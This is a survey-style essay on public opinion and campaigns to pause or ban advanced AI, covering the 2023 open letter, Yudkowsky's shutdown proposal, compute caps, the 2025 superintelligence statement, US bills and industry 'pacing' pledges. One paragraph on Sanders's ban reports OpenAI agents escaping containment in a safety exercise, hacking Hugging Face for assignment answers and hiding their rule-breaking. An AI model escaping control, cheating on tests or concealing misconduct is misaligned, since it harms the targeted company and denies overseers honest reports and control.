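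Robohub's *What does the UK public think about robots?* (2013) gives the British answers to the survey's question about where governments should ban robots. Sixty-one percent would have banned them from caring for children, the elderly and disabled people, 30 percent from education, 30 percent from healthcare, and only 11 percent from housework. Sixty-four percent named military and security work as a priority for robots, more than chose manufacturing or space exploration.

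These answers show that people were willing to ban a technology from work they thought a human being should do, much as Weizenbaum had wanted in 1976. They do not indicate what people thought about superintelligence. Someone who feared that machines would take over might well have started by keeping them out of the army, but that was where the British most wanted them.

No national poll before 2014 seems to have asked about superintelligence. De Garis had asked only his own lecture audiences about it, and pollsters did not ask the public regularly until 2023.

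## The calls for a pause or a ban since 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. It could write programs, pass professional exams and discuss almost any subject, though it often made mistakes. Before the end of the month, more than a thousand people had asked AI companies to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4. Campaigners have since asked for longer and stricter halts, and in September 2026 two members of the US Congress proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

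### The six-month letter

The first call came in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American charity that works on extreme risks from technology. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included every important developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly.

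The companies would spend the six months writing shared safety rules with outside experts, and independent auditors would check that everyone followed them. The rules were meant to ensure that any system that met them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". All other AI research could continue, and people could keep using GPT-4. The signers also wanted governments to track large concentrations of computing power and to make developers liable for harm.

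The letter did not explain how to tell whether a system is more powerful than GPT-4, which is hard to know before training it. The number of operations used in training would have been a workable substitute measure. OpenAI had recently written that at some point the leading developers might need to limit how fast they increased computing power. The signers replied that this point had come, but they proposed no numerical limit. Nobody knew how to meet the letter's standard of showing that such a system was safe beyond a reasonable doubt, so the pause would have had to last far longer than six months or end with the problem unsolved.

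The letter had 1,125 signatures when Business Insider reported on it at the end of March, and 27,565 by 5 May. Several signers had written about the danger before 2014. Roman Yampolskiy had helped write the conclusion that relinquishment was not viable, but that conclusion was about giving up AGI permanently, so it was consistent with supporting a pause. Steve Omohundro, who had argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself, also signed. So did the historian George Dyson, whose 1997 book *Darwin Among the Machines* took its title from Butler's letter.

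Two other signers had once been less worried. Benjamin Kuipers had expected a superhuman machine to go mad from boredom. Bart Selman had co-chaired the AAAI panel that recommended reassuring the public. Another member of that panel, Andrew Ng, called the proposed pause a terrible idea and thought governments should not halt technologies they did not understand.

Ray Kurzweil declined to sign the letter, for reasons that had hardly changed since 2000. He considered the threshold too vague to be practical, expected those who paused to fall behind those who did not, and wanted narrower measures that would not delay research in medicine and energy. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors also criticized the letter, although the first work it cites is their paper on the dangers of language models. They complained that the signers worried about imaginary future minds while companies were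 already exploiting workers and spreading false information.

The letter does not cite Joy, de Garis or Berglas. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the only work in its references first published before 2015. The signers list human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and eugenics as proof that societies can pause a dangerous technology. Annas and colleagues had wanted to ban the first two. Unlike those technologies, language models already had many millions of users. But the signers asked only for a halt to stronger models, which did not exist yet, so they could still use McKibben's argument that it is easier to give up something nobody has.

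No leading company announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, which suggests that OpenAI could have agreed to much of the six-month pause without changing its plans. Elon Musk, the best-known signer, had set up an AI company, xAI, that same March and announced it in July. In December Google announced Gemini and reported that its largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. For much of 2023 no company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4, but that was because OpenAI's competitors needed time to catch up.

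### Yudkowsky's call to shut it all down

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign either. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published on TIME's website on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none but that the signers were "asking for too little to solve it".

He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and to stop all large training runs. The moratorium would be worldwide and indefinite, and it would bind governments and armies as well as companies. Governments would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years as training methods became more efficient. They would also track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

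Yudkowsky set no end date for the moratorium. AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its present state, and he thought that learning to make superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long, or upwards of thirty years. He was willing to consider one exemption, for systems trained only on problems in biology, but would have dropped it at once if it complicated the agreement.

This was a large change. In 2008 he had written that halting a technology requires an impossible unanimity, and he had wanted a small team to build a safe superintelligence first. His technical reason, as he wrote in TIME, was that nobody had a plan and AI was gaining abilities "vastly, vastly ahead" of anyone's understanding of how to align it, or make it pursue what people want. His political reason was that, according to friends, people outside the industry who first heard that AGI might cause human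 extinction tended to answer that perhaps nobody should build it. He wrote that this gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because it was saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years.

He did not explain in the article what had become of his earlier objections, but the measures he proposed address some of them. In 2008 he had worried that laptops would eventually be as powerful as supercomputers, and a limit that falls every year addresses this. He had also worried that a single defector could ruin a ban, and the airstrikes he proposed would force even countries that refused to join to obey. In 2022 he had already allowed that a complete worldwide halt might work. When he asked for most of one a year later, he had changed his mind more about whether asking was worthwhile than about what would work.

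The airstrikes got most of the attention, and a reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing. Many people on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about AI, agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger but argued at length about the remedy in a discussion titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. One reader objected that bombing a country that never signed a treaty does not enforce the treaty. Others replied that states would probably respond in much the same way to a country that openly built biological weapons, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come first.

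A defender of the plan pointed out that Israel had destroyed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007, and that neither attack had led to war. Another reader answered that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. The threat might deter a small country, but its main weakness is that the country most likely to build a rival cluster is China, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky was prepared to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. That makes sense to someone who, like him, is nearly certain that AI will otherwise kill everyone. A reader who put the chance below 20 percent called the plan "absolutely insane".

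The plan would be much less dangerous if China joined the agreement, because the threat would then apply only to countries and groups that both China and the United States wanted to stop. One reader thought China might join, since its leaders also want to survive.

Some readers feared that the article would discredit everyone who worried about AI. One tested this by sending it to four friends outside the field. The first found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill people but favoured slowing down drastically as a precaution. The second thought the article overwrought but agreed that something powerful, poorly understood and fast-moving needs safeguards. Four friends are too few to represent public opinion, but in a poll that campaigners reported in 2025, most people also wanted to hold superintelligence back.

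### Aguirre's limits on computing power

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute and signed its 2023 letter, proposed more detailed controls in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). He asked governments to close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence. He defined AGI by its autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would let companies build systems that have one or two of these properties to a high degree, but he wanted to prevent the combination of all three at or above the level of the most capable people.

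The main instrument would be a compute cap, a legal limit on computing power. Developers would have to count and report the computing power they use, and governments would set one limit on training a system and another on running it. Aguirre wanted the second limit to keep a system from operating too fast, which would at least restrain a machine like Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner. To enforce the limits, chipmakers would build security features into AI chips, like those phone makers already use for other purposes. Inspectors would have only a handful of chip companies to watch.

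Developers of the most dangerous systems would be strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Those who built weaker or more controllable systems would be exempt. The most capable systems would also need extensive safety guarantees before anyone developed them. National governments could begin on their own, but Aguirre expected that international agreements would be needed in the longer run.

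He wrote that people might one day decide to open the gates and build more powerful systems, but only after they had learned to do it safely, and that humanity as a whole should make that decision. In his introduction he traced the warning from Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible.

Many of the dangers Aguirre described would remain even if engineers learned to make an AI do exactly what its owner wanted. A few companies could take over most of the economy, or a country might attack a rival that was about to gain a decisive advantage. He also feared that people would lose the future to a second intelligent species, however kindly it treated them, a worry McKibben would have recognised. These dangers make Aguirre's case harder to answer by pointing to progress in safety research.

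In place of AGI he wanted "Tool AI", which would be powerful but remain under human control. This is close to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, with a clearer rule for what to forbid. But engineers can combine the three properties after training. By 2025 companies already had systems that were general and quite intelligent, and Aguirre noted that they were putting vast resources into autonomy. A programmer can make a chatbot more autonomous by running it in a loop and giving it tools, such as a web browser, which takes far less computing power than training the model. A cap on training would not prevent this unless it were low enough to make the model itself harmless. Much would therefore depend on the second cap and on liability, which could discourage companies from adding autonomy but not physically stop them.

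### Eight chips and a ban on research

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares, unlike Yudkowsky, had signed the 2023 letter. A page on the book's website, *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, sets out the limits they want. They would make it illegal for a person to own more than about eight of Nvidia's H100s, the top AI chips of 2024, without monitoring, and they would also ban AI research.

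They argued that humanity should not try to find out exactly how large a data centre has to be before it becomes risky, because everyone dies if the limit is too high, whereas a limit that is too low only gives a few people trouble with interesting projects. They did not claim to know that nine chips are dangerous. They added that nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so few private owners would notice the rule.

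Under the limit, the owner of eight H100s would need about 200 years to train a model equivalent to GPT-4 by the same methods. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second but typically runs at perhaps 40 percent of that rate in training, so eight would perform about 10²³ operations in a year. OpenAI has not published how many operations it used to train GPT-4, but outside estimates put the number at around 2 × 10²⁵.

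However, the methods improve. If programmers doubled the methods' efficiency every year, the 200 years would shrink to one year in less than eight years. A limit of eight chips might therefore keep people below GPT-4's level for only about eight years, although training something far more capable would take longer. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged in If Anyone Builds It that the period in which AI needs enormous computing power "won't last forever", because people could study existing language models and learn enough to invent more efficient programs. They wanted to ban research to slow this down. The falling limit in Yudkowsky's TIME article served the same purpose, but if it kept falling, it would eventually cover ordinary computers.

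A ban on research would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. A few mathematicians can work on an algorithm without a data centre, and legislators would have to distinguish dangerous ideas about machine learning from harmless statistics. The ban could still work reasonably well even if it only kept results from spreading, because a team working in secret would lose most of its colleagues and have no large cluster to test its ideas on.

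Owners could also pool their chips, as they could have under Berglas's ceiling. A thousand people with eight chips each could connect all 8,000 over the internet, though the slow connections would waste much of the chips' capacity. Inspectors would therefore need to watch for groups as well as large owners.

In November 2025 researchers at the institute published a draft international agreement to cover what a book for general readers had left out. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs, tracked AI chips and prohibited dangerous research until development could proceed safely. People could keep using existing AI systems. The draft goes further than the treaty Wilson proposed in 2013, under which experts would have decided later whether AI needed any restriction.

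### The 2025 statement

While Yudkowsky and Soares were making their demands more exact, the Future of Life Institute tried one that almost anyone could sign. Its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The statement calls this a prohibition, but it is strictly a moratorium because it has conditions for ending.

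According to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the first signers included Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The statement has since gathered at least 71,390 signatures, about 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. That is more than two and a half times as many as the 2023 letter had after six weeks.

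People with so little in common could agree on the statement because it leaves out most of what they might have disagreed about, including who would enforce the prohibition and which research would have to stop before anyone had built a superintelligence. It describes a superintelligence as a system that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A company could build a system that fell just short of that description without violating the prohibition.

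The first condition is hard to satisfy because scientists cannot test a superintelligence before one exists. They would have to reach consensus from theory and from experiments on weaker systems, which may behave differently. Engineers do sometimes agree about things they have not yet built, because they understand the principles well enough. A sceptic might still object that the moratorium would never end, but the signers could reasonably answer that people who lack such an understanding should not build a superintelligence.

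The second condition would let people refuse a machine that scientists had found safe. Annas and colleagues had similarly argued that only a body representing everyone could approve redesigning the human species. The statement leaves open whether buy-in means a vote in each country, a worldwide vote or favorable opinion polls.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that in the organisers' own poll, 64 percent agreed with the demand and 5 percent supported the status quo. The question came from campaigners, and "not until it is safe" is easy to agree with. Even so, 5 percent is very little support for what the companies were doing.

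### Two bills in the US Congress

The demands reached the US Congress on 25 March 2026, when Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the Senate. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, supported it in the House of Representatives. The bill would stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it would also forbid upgrades to existing data centres and ban the export of advanced chips to countries without comparable laws. The bill's opening findings cite both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement.

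In its press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office also quoted the people he wanted to restrain. Musk had said he would certainly slow AI down if he could. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January that he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had been "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. Amodei was one of the three people who had questioned Yudkowsky's plans in 2013.

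A halt to construction is much easier to police than a halt to research, because a building site that needs its own power supply is hard to hide. But companies could have kept training larger models in their existing data centres. The law that would end the moratorium would also have to protect workers, privacy and civil rights, so the bill addressed more than the danger of superintelligence. The Data Center Coalition, which represents data centre owners, objected in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* that a moratorium would eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs, cost local governments billions in tax and slow critical services.

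Sanders went further in early September, when he announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said it was unclear how much support he would get, but concluded that he saw an audience for much more aggressive AI policy. In the announcement, he referred to a recent attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company to find the answers to their assignment. The agents had told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules, and had tried to hide it.

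Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, unveiled the full bill on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a superintelligence. A new federal department would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, about the same as for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere else.

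The bill treats other advanced AI less severely. Companies would have to pause its development until the department was running and had made safety rules. After that, they would have to submit their plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains. So the bill combines a moratorium and a licensing scheme with a permanent ban on superintelligence, which only a later act of Congress could end.

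The weakest part of the bill is its definition of superintelligence. It covers a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, but also any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second criterion describes AGI rather than superintelligence. It arguably covers models that companies were already selling when Sanders and Casar wrote the bill, and a strict official could order their destruction. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs, so the department might read "broad range" leniently. But a law that carries 20 years in prison should not depend on officials reading it leniently.

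Sanders and Casar also want to ban systems with what they call precursor characteristics, such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify themselves. The advantage is that inspectors could test for some of these abilities before a system became superintelligent. The ability to deceive is a poor test, however, because any model that can write a convincing villain or play poker well has it. A rule against models that do deceive their users would be easier to apply, though only at a later stage.

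The bill has supporters inside the industry. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who objected to "playing such games" with a technology that might turn out very well or very badly. Another supporter, Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in existential catastrophe.

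The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach. Others, some of them in the industry, objected to a compulsory pause in the United States without an agreement that also bound China. Sanders answered that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That treaty is a fair precedent for an agreement between rivals, but it limited weapons that both countries already had in excess and did not expect to profit from.

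### Companies that want to slow down but not stop

In 2026 many people at the AI companies also began to ask for the means to slow AI development. Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of the leading American companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort. The effort would develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which is the use of AI to build better AI. The signers did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that they included senior people from all the major Western laboratories.

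According to Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed "for much longer". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote the most detailed plan, arguing that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that work on its risks needed time to catch up. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that the plan would give outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops at each company, so that they could watch its safety work as closely as its employees do. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to this. The companies would then coordinate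 with one another and with democratic governments, which would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

All of this falls short of the pause the signers asked for in 2023. Altman said that pacing does not mean stopping, and that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected even this, arguing that every company already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. Jensen Huang of Nvidia saw no need for new laws, because customers would not buy a product that did not work properly. Both men overlook the danger that worried Good and Yudkowsky. A company has good reason to avoid harming its customers, but if its model might harm everybody, the company bears only a small part of the risk and keeps all the profit.

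Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that any of these companies could slow down at once without waiting for the rest. But competition has driven part of their progress, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026 while its safety work continued. Under these pressures, a company will probably slow down only if its rivals do.

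By the end of November Amodei had made his disagreement with a pause explicit in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thought the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern the systems. He called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believed AI could be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

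Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He wanted companies to pause research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. The two governments would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China was determined to race regardless, American companies should resume, but go as slowly as they could without losing.

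They disagree mainly about how long safety will take. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and Chinese companies keep a steady pace. If the Americans stop completely, they lose their lead in nine months. If they work at half speed, the lead lasts eighteen months, during which they make nine months' worth of progress. Either way they gain nine months for safety research, and they cannot gain more without falling behind. That may be enough if Amodei is right that careful companies can make the risk very small fairly soon. Lifland thought safety would take many years, in which case only an agreement with China can provide the time. Yudkowsky, who expected to need thirty years, has even more reason to want one.

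Lifland's plan has the advantage of testing whether China would agree instead of assuming that it would not. He accepts that a pause that failed to produce an agreement would use up part of the lead. Amodei's other reason, the benefits of AI, is harder to weigh. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei expected AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a pause of a few years would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented, and whether it was worthwhile would depend on how much it reduced the chance of everyone dying.

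### What the public thinks

Campaigners for a ban say the public agrees with them. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that large majorities, when asked, would rather have AI developed slowly and carefully and do not want machines more intelligent than people to take their jobs.

But people can want to slow AI down for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Cappelletti cites a 2026 AP-NORC Center poll in which 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 percent a year earlier. Such people may support a moratorium on data centres without having an opinion on superintelligence. Still, if the poll that accompanied the 2025 statement is even roughly right, most voters would support a politician who proposed to hold back superintelligence, which Joy and Berglas had no reason to expect.

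### What governments have done

Governments began to discuss the danger within months of the 2023 letter. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell the US government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but he did not limit how many they could use. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm, and they committed to further talks and research. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

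Trump has opposed international limits ever since. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported. He hosted China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington the same week, and Sanders urged the two men to agree to ban superintelligence. Trump assumed that a superintelligence would obey whoever built it, which the campaigners doubt.

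Two international initiatives followed in November. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to warn one another of serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, so signatories can still train any AI system. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

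On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight. His appeal does not restrict development either, and he has no power to make governments act. A framework could later include a limit on computing power or a ban on superintelligence, but only if the governments whose companies lead the field agreed. The American president had rejected international control of AI two months before his appeal.
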